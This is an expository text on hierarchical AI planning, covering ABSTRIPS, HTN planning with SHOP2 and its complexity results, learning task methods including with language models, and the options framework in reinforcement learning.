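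Knoblock's work on the Tower of Hanoi shows how much it matters how a puzzle is described. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. When the description has separate operators for each disk, ALPINE finds one level per disk and plans the largest disk first. When it has one general operator for moving any disk, the basic algorithm finds no levels. Knoblock had to extend the program to work out first what the general operator meant for each disk.

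A camera image has no list of conditions, but it can have a coarse version too. Sacerdoti compared his approach with a method of finding edges in a picture. The program first looks for edges in a shrunken copy, where there is less to search, and then searches the full picture only near the edges it found. As in ABSTRIPS, a quick search on a simplified problem guides a slower one.

Shrinking a picture, however, removes small details, whereas ABSTRIPS leaves out conditions that are easy to achieve. Reducing a 64 × 64 colour picture to 8 × 8 turns 12,288 numbers into 192, each an average over a block of 64 pixels. A closed door may fill a third of the picture and still be a minor detail for a robot that can open doors. A bolt that would stop the robot may be only a few pixels wide, so it would be among the first things lost.

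Shrinking a picture also does not let the planner ignore one chosen condition. When ABSTRIPS ignores `DoorOpen`, it can plan as if the door were open and still keep exact track of which room the box is in. In the shrunken picture, an open door and a closed one may still look different, while the box has blended into the floor. To ignore only the door, a program would have to treat all pictures that differ just in the door's state as equivalent, and averaging pixels gives it no way to identify which differences come from the door.

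## Hierarchical task networks: breaking tasks into subtasks

ABSTRIPS starts from a goal, such as `InRoom(box1, room2)`, and may use any operator that helps make it true. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts from a task, such as "deliver the box to Room 2", and a set of methods, which are recipes for breaking tasks into smaller tasks. It applies these methods until only executable actions remain. The hierarchy in HTN planning lies in the methods, which a person normally writes, whereas in ABSTRIPS it is a ranking of preconditions.

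Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, use a house to explain how a task differs from a goal. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but it does not perform the task of building one. A round trip to New York is difficult to express as a single goal because its final state is the same as if the traveller had stayed at home.

The methods also limit what a plan can contain, because an HTN planner can change its list of tasks only by decomposing compound tasks with the methods it has (Bercher and Höller, 2018, *Tutorial*, conference slides). Suppose `door1` is closed and no method mentions opening doors. ABSTRIPS would add `Open(door1)` to its plan, but an HTN planner would find no plan.

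Erol and colleagues consider it useful that methods can exclude unwanted plans. A classical planner that has to get somebody to New York by car might first have the person take driving lessons and get a licence. Whoever writes the methods can prevent this by making the driving method available only to people who already have a licence.

### Tasks, methods and solutions

States and operators work as they do in STRIPS. Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, give a compact version of the other definitions:

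- A **primitive task** is the name of an action. It has exactly one operator.
- A **compound task** is the name of an activity that the planner has to break down. It can have any number of methods.
- A **task network** is a triple ⟨*T*, ≺, *α*⟩. *T* is a finite set of labels, *α* assigns a task to each label, and ≺ is a partial order that determines which labels come before which others.
- A **method** is a pair ⟨*c*, *tn*⟩ of a compound task *c* and a task network *tn* that may replace it.
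- An **HTN problem** consists of the facts, tasks, operators and methods, an initial state *s*_I, an initial task network *tn*_I and a set of goal facts *g*, which may be empty.

The labels distinguish repeated occurrences of the same task, for instance when a robot goes through a door, comes back and goes through it again. The order is partial because some tasks can happen in either order. If the robot has to deliver a box and switch off a lamp, the network can contain both tasks without an arrow between them.

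To decompose a compound task with label *t*, the planner removes *t* from the network and inserts the labels *T*_m of the method's own network:

*T′* = (*T* \ {*t*}) ∪ *T*_m.

Every task that had to come before *t* must now come before all the inserted tasks, and every task that had to come after *t* must come after all of them. The inserted tasks keep their order from the method.

A task network is a solution if the planner can obtain it from *tn*_I by decompositions, if it contains only primitive tasks, and if at least one permitted order of those tasks is executable from *s*_I and ends in a state containing *g*. The last condition also applies to a classical plan, but here a sequence of actions that leads to *g* counts only if the methods can produce it.

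### How SHOP2 finds a plan

SHOP2 is an HTN planner from the University of Maryland. Its methods have preconditions of their own, and both methods and operators contain variables that the planner fills with object names. The procedure that Nau, Au and colleagues (2003) describe in *SHOP2* takes a state, a partially ordered set of tasks, and the operators and methods. It starts with an empty plan and works as follows:

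1. If no tasks are left, return the plan.
2. Choose a task that does not have to wait for any other remaining task.
3. If the task is primitive, check the preconditions of its operator in the current state. If they hold, apply the operator to the state, add the action to the end of the plan and remove the task from the network.
4. If the task is compound, find the methods for it whose preconditions hold in the current state. Choose one, bind its variables to object names, and replace the task with the method's subtasks.
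5. If no operator or method is applicable, return to the most recent choice and try another alternative. If every alternative has failed, there is no plan.
6. Otherwise, continue from step 1.

In step 2, if the planner has just decomposed a task, it must also choose one of the new subtasks next. Nau and colleagues explain why with an example of two packages and two trucks. The method for transporting a package requires an available truck, and one of its first actions is to reserve that truck. If the planner chose truck 1 for the first package and then turned to the second package before making the reservation, truck 1 would still appear available. Under the rule, the planner reserves truck 1 first, so the second package gets truck 2.

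SHOP2 adds actions to the plan in the order the robot or vehicle will carry them out, so it has a complete description of the current state whenever it checks a precondition. This makes complicated preconditions fairly easy to handle. In an air travel example, the planner uses the distance, fuel level and rate of consumption to infer whether an aircraft has enough fuel. It can also call an outside program, such as one that finds the shortest route on a map.

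### Delivering the box

Take the box problem from the opening section, with the robot in Room 2, the box in Room 1 and the operators `GoThru` and `PushThru` in their original, simpler form. Suppose somebody has written two methods for delivering a box and one for getting the robot to a neighbouring room:

```
Deliver(b, to)     Get box b into room "to".

   method push-now
      precondition:  InRoom(b, from), Connects(d, from, to)
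      subtasks:      PushThru(b, d, from, to)

   method fetch-first
      precondition:  InRoom(b, from), Connects(d, from, to)
      subtasks:      GetTo(from), then PushThru(b, d, from, to)

GetTo(to)          Get the robot into room "to".

   method walk
      precondition:  InRoom(robot, from), Connects(d, from, to)
      subtasks:      GoThru(d, from, to)
```

The initial task network contains one task, `Deliver(box1, room2)`. The planner tries `push-now` first because it is listed first. The table's second column marks where the procedure reads a symbolic fact, and the third marks where it binds a variable to an object name.

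| Step | Facts read | Names bound | State afterwards | Tasks left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decompose `Deliver` with `push-now` | `InRoom(box1, room1)`, `Connects(door1, room1, room2)` | From the task: `b` = `box1`, `to` = `room2`. From the facts: `from` = `room1`, `d` = `door1` | Robot in Room 2, box in Room 1 | `PushThru(box1, door1, room1, room2)` |
| 2. Try `PushThru`, fail and backtrack | `InRoom(box1, room1)` is true, `InRoom(robot, room1)` is false | None; the bindings from step 1 are undone | Robot in Room 2, box in Room 1 | `Deliver(box1, room2)` |
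| 3. Decompose `Deliver` with `fetch-first` | `InRoom(box1, room1)`, `Connects(door1, room1, room2)` | The same four as in step 1 | Robot in Room 2, box in Room 1 | `GetTo(room1)`, `PushThru(...)` |
| 4. Decompose `GetTo` with `walk` | `InRoom(robot, room2)`, `Connects(door1, room2, room1)` | From the task: `to` = `room1`. From the facts: `from` = `room2`, `d` = `door1` | Robot in Room 2, box in Room 1 | `GoThru(door1, room2, room1)`, `PushThru(...)` |
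| 5. Apply `GoThru` | `InRoom(robot, room2)`, `Connects(door1, room2, room1)` | None | Robot in Room 1, box in Room 1 | `PushThru(...)` |
| 6. Apply `PushThru` | `InRoom(box1, room1)`, `InRoom(robot, room1)`, `Connects(door1, room1, room2)` | None | Robot in Room 2, box in Room 2 | None |

The result is the two-step plan that STRIPS found by working back from the goal. SHOP2 reached it without checking add lists for actions that might help, because its methods already specified that a robot in the wrong room should go to the box before pushing it.

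If the precondition of `push-now` had included `InRoom(robot, from)`, the planner would have rejected this method in step 1 and avoided the dead end. The omission wastes one step here, but in a larger problem the planner might decompose dozens of tasks before an operator fails.

Every step in the table reads at least two facts. The names `box1` and `room2` come from the task a person typed in, while the planner finds `room1` and `door1` by matching preconditions against the list of facts. If a second door connected the rooms, the same precondition would have two matches, and each would start a separate branch of the search. Whoever writes a method can have SHOP2 sort the matches, for example to try the nearest door first.

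SHOP2 also draws a conclusion from a missing fact. In step 2, it treats `InRoom(robot, room1)` as false because that fact is not in the list and cannot be inferred from it. In step 6, the fact is in the list, but only because `GoThru` added it in step 5. The real robot has not moved yet, so a camera could not confirm this fact.

### From NOAH to HDDL

The first planner of this kind, NOAH, came almost thirty years before SHOP2. Earl Sacerdoti built it at SRI after ABSTRIPS, and Tate (1983), in *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN*, traces all the hierarchical planners that left actions partly unordered back to it. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) introduced the procedural net, which represents a plan as a partially ordered set of actions. People usually carry out a plan one step at a time, but NOAH left the order open while it worked out the steps, so it avoided early decisions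 that it might have had to reverse.

Unordered tasks can interfere with each other. Suppose one task is to deliver the box through `door1` and another is to close `door1`. After each round of decomposition, NOAH used procedures called critics to detect such conflicts. Here, a critic would detect that closing the door deletes a condition needed for pushing the box, and would put the push first. Neither order works if each of two actions deletes a precondition of the other, which Aiello and Georgievski call a double-cross interaction. The planner then has to change one of the actions or add a step between them.

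SRI used NOAH in a system that guided an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor. According to Tate (1976), the system gave the apprentice a task, and if the apprentice did not know how to do it, NOAH broke it down further. The system could therefore also use the planning hierarchy to explain a task at different levels of detail.

NOAH made one choice at each stage and could not undo it, so it failed on some problems that had solutions. NONLIN, which Austin Tate wrote in Edinburgh, could return to an earlier choice and try an alternative. It also recorded which action supplied each condition and which later action needed it. When a new action threatened one of these conditions, NONLIN could find the smallest set of ordering constraints to protect it.

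Project managers already had methods for scheduling a network of jobs, but somebody had to draw up the network first. In *Generating Project Networks*, Tate (1977) aimed to produce these networks automatically. A partially ordered plan suited this purpose because an unnecessary ordering constraint, such as making the electricians wait for the painters, leaves the scheduling program with fewer options. Tate's *A Review of Knowledge-Based Planning Techniques* lists house building, turbine overhaul and naval logistics among NONLIN's applications.

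SIPE, by David Wilkins at SRI, treated objects as resources that two actions might need at the same time. With only one robot, two unordered pushing tasks conflict even though neither deletes a precondition of the other. SIPE could also repair a plan after unexpected events during execution. Its applications included planning missions on an aircraft carrier and planning construction projects. *A least commitment approach to planning construction projects with repeated cycles* describes how it generated the network of activities for a multi-storey building from a description of its parts. In Edinburgh, NONLIN's successor O-Plan kept an agenda of unresolved problems in the plan and checked time and resource limits as it worked through them. Later versions also used this approach to repair plans during execution.

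For almost two decades, these programs were the only definition of HTN planning. Erol and colleagues complained that researchers had formalised ideas such as partial ordering only after moving them into STRIPS-style planning, and had dismissed task decomposition as a trick for saving time. In 1994 they published a formal semantics for HTN planning and a planning procedure called UMCP. They proved that every plan UMCP returned was a solution, and that it would find a solution if one existed.

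NOAH and its successors built partially ordered plans, which could leave the order of two actions open, but the planners then could not always determine which facts would be true between those actions. SHOP, the 1999 predecessor of SHOP2, instead planned actions in the order they would be executed and required the subtasks of each method to be in a fixed sequence. SHOP2 also planned in this order but allowed partially ordered tasks in its input, so it could interleave the subtasks of two deliveries.

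PANDA, developed at the University of Ulm, went back to partially ordered plans. It combined task decomposition with causal links similar to those in NONLIN. A causal link records that one action supplies a condition another action needs. PANDA later grew into a family of planners that use several search techniques.

For a long time, almost every HTN planner had its own input language. In 2020, a group that included Höller and Bercher published HDDL, an extension of PDDL with compound tasks and methods. The `fetch-first` method looks like this in HDDL:

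```
(:method fetch-first
  :parameters (?b - box ?from ?to - room ?d - door)
  :task (deliver ?b ?to)
  :precondition (and (inroom ?b ?from) (connects ?d ?from ?to))
  :ordered-subtasks (and (getto ?from)
                         (pushthru ?b ?d ?from ?to)))
```

### Why no program can solve every HTN problem

A classical planning problem without function symbols has a finite number of states. The box example has four, so any plan with more than three steps passes through some state twice, and the planner can remove the steps between the two visits. The planner therefore has to check only a finite number of plans to conclude that none works.

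An HTN planner cannot cut loops out of a plan, because a task may require them. A robot that has to inspect Room 1 and come back must return to the state in which it started, so removing the loop would remove the inspection. So there may be no limit on how long a plan has to be. Erol and colleagues proved that general HTN planning is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine whether a plan exists for every HTN problem. A program that tries longer and longer decompositions will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may run forever if there is none.

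The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for rewriting symbols. The rule *A* → *aAb* replaces the symbol *A* with the letter *a*, another *A* and the letter *b*, just as a method can replace a compound task with three subtasks. Given two grammars, Erol and colleagues construct an HTN problem with two unordered main tasks. The first decomposes into actions that write a word of the first grammar, one letter at a time, and the second into actions that check a word of the second grammar.

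The preconditions force the two tasks to take turns. An action that writes *a* can run only on the first task's turn, and it adds the fact that the current letter is *a*. The second task must then check for an *a*, which deletes this fact and returns the turn to the first task. A plan exists only if both grammars can produce the same word, and no program can decide this for every pair of grammars.

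The state in this construction contains only the current letter and whose turn it is. The difficulty comes from the unfinished subtasks. Each main task can build up an unlimited list of them, which works as a memory, and interleaving lets the two memories interact. A planner can use only the front of a single ordered list, but with two lists it can simulate any computer program. This is possible even with small methods. The version that Erol and colleagues use has no variables, and each method has at most two subtasks, in a fixed order.

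The same feature makes HTN planning more expressive than STRIPS. Suppose `Errand` has two methods, one that replaces it with `Load`, `Errand`, `Unload` and one that replaces it with nothing. If both actions are always possible, the plans consist of any number of loads followed by the same number of unloads. No STRIPS problem has exactly this set of plans, because its finite set of facts can represent counts only up to some fixed number. HTN methods can also reproduce any STRIPS problem, using a single compound task. The task has one method for each operator, which performs the action and then repeats the task, and another method that ends the sequence. With these methods, an HTN planner searches the same sequences as a classical planner and gains nothing from the hierarchy.

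### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

Restrictions on task order and on recursion both help. If every task network is totally ordered, so that its tasks form a single sequence, the planner cannot interleave the subtasks of different tasks. Recursion occurs when a task can appear again in its own decomposition. For example, a method for delivering many boxes might deliver one box and then call itself for the rest. This is tail recursion, because the task reappears only at the end. `Errand` is not tail-recursive, because it reappears in the middle.

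*Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) establishes the exact complexity for the combinations of these restrictions. The table also includes two restricted cases from Erol and colleagues: networks with only primitive tasks, and "regular" problems, in which each network has at most one compound task, which comes last.

| Compound tasks and recursion | Order | Without variables | With variables |
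|---|---|---|---|
| No compound tasks | Total | Polynomial time | NP |
| No compound tasks | Partial | NP | NP |
| Regular | Either | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| No recursion | Total | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| No recursion | Partial | NEXPTIME | 2-NEXPTIME |
| Tail recursion | Total | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Tail recursion | Partial | EXPSPACE | 2-EXPSPACE |
| Any recursion | Total | EXPTIME | 2-EXPTIME |
| Any recursion | Partial | Undecidable | Undecidable |

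Apart from the polynomial and undecidable cases, each problem is among the hardest in its class. A program can check a proposed solution to an NP problem in polynomial time, but finding one may take much longer. EXPTIME allows time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and EXPSPACE allows memory that does. NEXPTIME allows exponential time to check a proposed solution, and the prefix "2-" means that the exponent grows exponentially. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete without variables and EXPSPACE-complete with them, so regular problems and totally ordered problems with tail recursion are exactly as hard as classical planning.

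Problems without recursion can still have very long plans. If each of 20 methods replaces its task with two copies of the next, simpler task in a chain, the first task becomes 2²⁰ actions, or about a million. The planner may have to work through all of them.

Ordering tasks limits how many are waiting at once. Alford and colleagues calculate the limit for tail-recursive problems with *k* initial tasks, at most *r* subtasks per method and *h* levels of tasks. In a totally ordered problem, the planner always works on the first task, so the list never contains more than *k* + *r* × *h* tasks. In a partially ordered problem, the planner can start on all the tasks before it finishes any, so the bound is *k* × *r*ʰ. With one initial task, four subtasks per method and five levels, the bound is 21 tasks for a totally ordered problem and 1,024 for a partially ordered one.

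Alford and colleagues found that many of the complexity classes for problems with variables are lower if the tasks in each method contain no names of particular objects. The methods for delivering the box meet this restriction, since their tasks use the variables `b` and `d` rather than `box1` or `door1`. The name `robot` appears only in a precondition, which the restriction does not cover. Under this restriction, partially ordered problems without recursion drop from 2-NEXPTIME to NEXPTIME, and those with tail recursion drop from 2-EXPSPACE to EXPSPACE.

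Small changes to a problem's definition can also make it undecidable. Tang and Bercher relaxed the definition of regular problems in two ways. The first change allowed any initial task network but still required each method to put its compound task last. The second kept the restriction on the initial network but let some methods put the compound task first and others put it last. The problem stayed PSPACE-complete under either change alone. With both changes, it became undecidable, even with only two unordered tasks at the start and at most one action and one compound task in each method.

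Tang and Bercher also found that planning researchers had been using two definitions of "regular" without noticing. The text of the original paper by Erol and colleagues allows the compound task anywhere in the sequence, as long as its position relative to every other task is fixed. A table in the same paper places it after all the primitive tasks, and later authors adopted this narrower definition while citing the proof for the broader one. The mismatch caused no error in this case, because planning is PSPACE-complete under both definitions.

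Interleaving is computationally hard even when no tasks are left to decompose. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) shows that finding an executable order for several independent chains of actions is NP-hard, even if the number of possible states is fixed. The problem takes polynomial time for a single chain. For example, if three robots each have a fixed list of actions, the planner may still have to search through the many ways of merging the lists.

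These are worst-case results, and a particular planner may not stop even on a problem in an easier class. SHOP2 searches depth-first, so it can run forever on a totally ordered problem if a method's first subtask is the same task that the method decomposes. But Nau and colleagues note that well-chosen methods sometimes reduce the time to solve a problem from exponential to polynomial. In the box example, the methods allow only two ways to deliver a box, and one of them fails after a single step.

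## Who writes the task hierarchy

Good methods can eliminate most of an HTN planner's search, but somebody has to write them. The box example needed three methods, and a realistic problem needs more. Nau and colleagues published their full SHOP2 description of ZenoTravel, a test problem in which aircraft carry people between cities. The planner decides who boards which aircraft, when to refuel, and whether to fly normally or "zoom", which is faster but burns more fuel.

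| Part | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates | 21 | 13 for people, aircraft, cities and fuel; 8 for goals, commitments, timing and cost |
| Operators | 9 | 5 actions (board, debark, refuel, fly, zoom); 4 for bookkeeping |
| Axioms (rules for inferring facts) | 5 | For example, what a flight would cost |
| Methods | 13 | 5 add timing to the actions; 8 contain the strategy |

The methods contain the advice on how to travel, and the task of transporting a person has three of them. If the person has already arrived, the planner does nothing. If there are aircraft in the same city, the person boards one, and the planner first tries the one with the most people on board. Otherwise the planner brings an aircraft from another city, trying the cheapest first and excluding any that is already committed elsewhere or is in a city where somebody is still waiting to leave. An aircraft could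 physically leave a waiting passenger behind, but the author ruled this out because the aircraft would probably have to come back.

It is easy to make mistakes when writing domain descriptions by hand. For the 2000 competition, the team wrote its descriptions for the earlier planner SHOP entirely by hand and got two wrong. SHOP returned incorrect plans, and the judges disqualified it from both domains. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program that translated the official PDDL operators, which gave them a correct starting point, and then added the strategy by hand.

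HTN notation sometimes takes less work than PDDL. The team also designed a transport problem, UM-Translog-2, for the 2002 competition. They found it fairly straightforward to write as an HTN but needed several months to work out a PDDL version for the other competitors.

### What the methods buy

At the 2002 International Planning Competition, three of the fourteen planners used hand-written advice about each domain. SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems, more than any other planner, and TLPlan solved 894. TALPlanner, which could not handle problems with numbers, solved 610, still several hundred more than the fully automated planners.

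The results are strong evidence that domain knowledge helps planners, but weak evidence that hierarchy does. TLPlan and TALPlanner have no task hierarchy. They use hand-written rules about which states to avoid and may search everywhere else. TLPlan solved nearly as many problems as SHOP2, and both TLPlan and TALPlanner were usually faster than SHOP2. The scores also leave out the work of writing the domain knowledge, although Nau and colleagues mention "a great deal of effort" in crafting the methods.

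The International Planning Competition introduced a track for hierarchical planners in 2020. Every planner received the same model, so the contest tested how well a program used a hierarchy that someone else had written (Behnke, Höller and Bercher, 2021, in *Proceedings of 10th International Planning Competition*). Eleven planners entered the next edition, which had 22 totally ordered domains and 10 partially ordered ones (*Proceedings of the Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Track*, 2023). PandaDealer, a descendant of PANDA, won all three totally ordered contests.

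In two of the three partially ordered contests, the winning planners first try to put the tasks into a fixed sequence and then pass the problem to a planner for totally ordered tasks. Wu and colleagues, who built them, concluded in the *Proceedings* that most partially ordered problems in practice do not need the extra expressive power that makes the general case undecidable. The contests do not measure how much the methods help, because no planner competed without them.

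### Where people already have procedures

Methods are easier to write when a profession has already documented its procedures. One of the 2023 domains, Ultralight-Cockpit, comes from a system to assist private pilots flying alone. Its creators, Kiam and Jamakatel, found HTNs a natural fit because pilots' handbooks describe emergencies as sequences of tasks, some of them abstract, without listing the states the aircraft passes through. The system uses the model to display instructions to a pilot in distress and to infer what the pilot is trying to do without repeatedly asking.

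To choose an emergency landing site, the planner needs information about each site's distance, obstacles, surface and slope. The competition organisers could generate this information at random. In a real emergency, the pilot, a map or a sensor has to supply it, however good the handbook is.

Other applications draw on existing expertise. De la Asunción, Castillo and colleagues describe SIADEX, a system from the University of Granada that designs plans for fighting forest fires. An early planner of the same type as SHOP played the declarer's hand in Bridge Baron, which won the 1997 world computer bridge championship.

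### Learning methods from example plans

If nobody has written the procedure down, a program may be able to extract it from plans that worked. *HTN-MAKER* (Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter, 2008) described such a program. The program takes the initial states of some classical planning problems, a solution to each, and a list of tasks annotated with their preconditions and effects. For example, `Deliver(b, to)` would have the effect `InRoom(b, to)`. The program works out which parts of a plan accomplish one of these tasks and builds methods from them.

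Methods that are individually correct may produce incorrect plans when combined. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025) recall in *ChatHTN* that, in the earlier work, methods learned from a single plan always gave correct results. As the program learned from more plans, its methods interacted unexpectedly, and some resulting plans did not accomplish their task. The remedy was to check the task's effects after each decomposition.

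Someone also has to write the annotations. The 2024 paper *Automatically Learning HTN Methods from Landmarks* introduced CurricuLAMA, a program that derives them from landmarks, which are facts that every solution must make true at some point. In the paper's experiments, CurricuLAMA approached a complete set of methods at about the same rate as HTN-MAKER.

A learner must also determine when a new method applies. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, use goal regression, which starts from the task's effects and goes backwards through the plan. At each action, the program removes the facts that the action adds and puts in the facts that it requires:

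needed before = (needed after − add) ∪ pre.

For the two-step plan that delivers the box, this gives the same kernels that Shakey's PLANEX checked while it ran a plan. The program uses the first kernel, the facts needed before `GoThru`, as the precondition of the new method. It replaces the names with variables, except for `robot`, which the operators mention by name:

```
Deliver(b, to)
   precondition:  InRoom(b, from), InRoom(robot, to),
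                  Connects(d, from, to), Connects(d, to, from)
   subtasks:      GoThru(d, to, from), then PushThru(b, d, from, to)
```

The method works for any box and any two connected rooms, but only if the robot starts in the room where the box has to go. The hand-written `fetch-first` leaves the robot's route to a separate task, `GetTo`, so it can also work when the robot starts elsewhere. Langley (2025), in *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning*, notes that conditions derived this way from single examples can be unnecessarily specific, and considers finding the conditions the weakest part of HTN learning. He concludes that learning has not yet replaced writing the methods by hand.

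The examples are symbolic from the start. Langley lists the predicates, the operators and the sample plans as the three inputs to an HTN learner. Regression uses all three because it depends on exactly which facts each action needs and adds. Some learners can use incomplete data. Xu and Muñoz-Avila cite a 2014 system by Zhuo, Muñoz-Avila and Yang that learned both methods and operators from plans missing some facts about the intermediate states, though the remaining facts were still predicates applied to named objects.

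A video of a robot moving boxes contains none of Langley's three inputs. A program would first have to name the actions and work out which facts hold before and after each one. Langley describes no HTN learner that starts from video or images, and he lists the invention of new predicates among the field's open problems.

### Asking a language model for the missing step

A language model can suggest a decomposition without any example plans, since its training text includes many descriptions of how people do things. ChatHTN, a planner by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, works like SHOP until it reaches a task for which it has no usable method. It then prompts GPT-4-turbo for a list of steps, supplying the task with its preconditions and effects, the current state and the operators. It prompts the model again to express those steps using only the available operators.

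ChatHTN puts the model's answer into its task list, followed by a verifier task that changes nothing and has the original task's effects as its preconditions. If the answer has the robot push the box from the wrong room, as `push-now` does, the ordinary precondition check rejects it. If the answer only has the robot go through the door, the action is possible, but `InRoom(box1, room2)` is still false when the verifier is checked, so the decomposition fails. Any plan ChatHTN returns therefore achieves its tasks, as long as the operators and the listed facts are correct.

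The tests covered one problem in each of three domains: package transport, household chores, and search and rescue. In each test, the researchers removed either one method or all the methods for one task. Because the model's answers varied, they allowed up to five attempts. ChatHTN solved all of these tests, most on the first attempt. It had the most trouble when the missing method was for the highest-level task, transporting a package, and in one case needed all five attempts. When the researchers made a problem unsolvable, the model still proposed plans, but the verifier tasks rejected them.

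Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended ChatHTN so that it applies goal regression to each successful answer from the language model and keeps the resulting method for the rest of the problem. They tested it on ten random problems in each of two domains, removing one method at a time, with plans of roughly 20 to 80 steps. The extended planner called the model less often than the original and solved at least as many problems. Both versions did poorly without the top-level method, because the model then had to write the whole plan.

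The learned methods contain only actions, never compound tasks, so they cannot be recursive. A program that learns from a site with two survivors gets a method for rescuing exactly two, and it has to query the model again when it finds three. A person still has to write the operators by hand, and must also write preconditions and effects for every compound task, which ordinary HTN planning does not require.

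### Asking a language model for the whole hierarchy

Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, gave the language model a larger job. Their framework, L2HP, asks a model to turn a description in English into a complete planning problem, either in PDDL or in its hierarchical extension, HDDL. They ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on 2,270 tasks from PlanBench, a standard test set, in both notations:

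| Result | PDDL | HDDL |
|---|---|---|
| The program could extract all the parts from the answer | 33.4% | 39.8% |
| The planner could load the problem | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| The planner found a plan | 17.7% | 0.75% |

The model failed to follow the answer template more than 60 per cent of the time, at about the same rate in both notations. The planner could then load 461 of the 757 PDDL problems that passed this first stage, but only 30 of the 903 HDDL problems.

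The researchers illustrate the typical errors with a world of stackable blocks. In one answer, the name `block` stands for both an object and a type of object, so the planner cannot load the problem. In another, the stacking action lacks the effect that one block is now on the other, so the planner finds no plan. In a third, a method omits the step of unstacking a block, and the planner returns a plan that is probably incomplete.

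PlanBench puts HDDL at a disadvantage in the comparison. Its texts give the actions, the initial state and the goal, but not how to divide the task, so Gemini 2.0 Flash had to invent the hierarchy as well as write it down. The model is also old now and had only one attempt, so the gap between the notations is more informative than the low absolute scores.

Work on ordinary PDDL in 2026 shows that correction can help a lot, at least with some models. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, language models revised their descriptions using feedback from landmarks and from a program that checks plans, and produced at least one description with a perfect score for every domain tested. *PDDLCoder* (2026) also lets a model edit its own output. A Gemma model produced valid syntax in 92.5 per cent of cases, compared with 37.7 per cent for GLM 4.7 Flash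 and 6.6 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The weaker models often repeated the same invalid edit until they ran out of attempts. Puerta-Merino and colleagues propose adding a similar repair step for HDDL.

Error messages help only with errors that a program can detect. A planner may solve a well-formed problem that differs from the one the user described. Comparing the plan with a known solution is not a reliable check, because a correct problem description can lead to a different plan and an incorrect one can lead to the same plan by coincidence. Puerta-Merino and colleagues suggest building test sets with reference hierarchies, or letting an agent carry out the plans in a simulated world and judging the description by how the agent behaves.

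## The options framework: multi-step actions in reinforcement learning

STRIPS operators and HTN methods describe actions in a vocabulary that people write in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns from this experience to maximize its total reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended this approach with options, which are multi-step actions such as leaving a room or opening a door. Options are defined without predicates, and an agent can plan with them much as it plans with single actions.

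### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually treats the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and two functions. *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for taking *a* in *s*. The process is Markov because both functions depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Unlike in classical planning, an action can have several possible outcomes, and rewards replace goal facts.

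A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …, where the discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The highest total that the agent can expect from a state *s* is the value of that state, *V*(*s*). It satisfies the Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ],

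where the sum runs over all states *s′*. A state is therefore worth the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to.

If the agent knows *p* and *r*, it can calculate the values by value iteration. It starts with a guess, such as zero for every state, and repeatedly applies the equation to every state. Each pass accounts for only one more action, so a reward 12 steps away does not affect a state's value until the twelfth pass.

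### The three parts of an option

An option is a triple ⟨*I*, *π*, *β*⟩:

- The **initiation set** *I* contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The **policy** *π* chooses the actions while the option is running.
- The **termination condition** *β*(*s*) is the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in state *s*.

Sutton and colleagues give the example of opening a door. Under the policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The termination condition is that the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states in which there is a door. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose single actions and longer options from the same list.

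While an option is running, the agent's actions depend on that option as well as on the current state. A robot in the middle of Room 2 may turn left if it is on its way to the lamp and right if it is on its way to the door. But when an option ends and the agent chooses the next one, the current state and the chosen option are enough to determine the probabilities of where that option will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will bring.

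A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is a decision process whose actions take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that any MDP with a fixed set of options is an SMDP, as long as the agent runs each option to its end. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because mathematicians had already developed planning and learning methods for SMDPs and proved that they converge.

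### Planning with option models

To plan with an option, an agent needs a model of its consequences. The reward model is the expected discounted reward collected along the way:

*r*(*s*, *o*) = E[ *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + … + *γ*ᵏ⁻¹*r*ₖ ],

where *k* is the number of steps until option *o* ends. The transition model combines where the option ends with how long it takes:

*p*(*s′* | *s*, *o*) = Σ *γ*ᵏ × Pr(*o* ends in *s′* after *k* steps), summed over *k* = 1, 2, 3, …

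Suppose an option always ends in the same doorway, after five steps half the time and after seven steps otherwise. With *γ* = 0.9, the entry for the doorway is ½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.9⁷, or about 0.53. The Bellman equation then has the same form as before, except that the discount is already inside the transition model:

*V*(*s*) = max over *o* of [ *r*(*s*, *o*) + Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *o*) *V*(*s′*) ].

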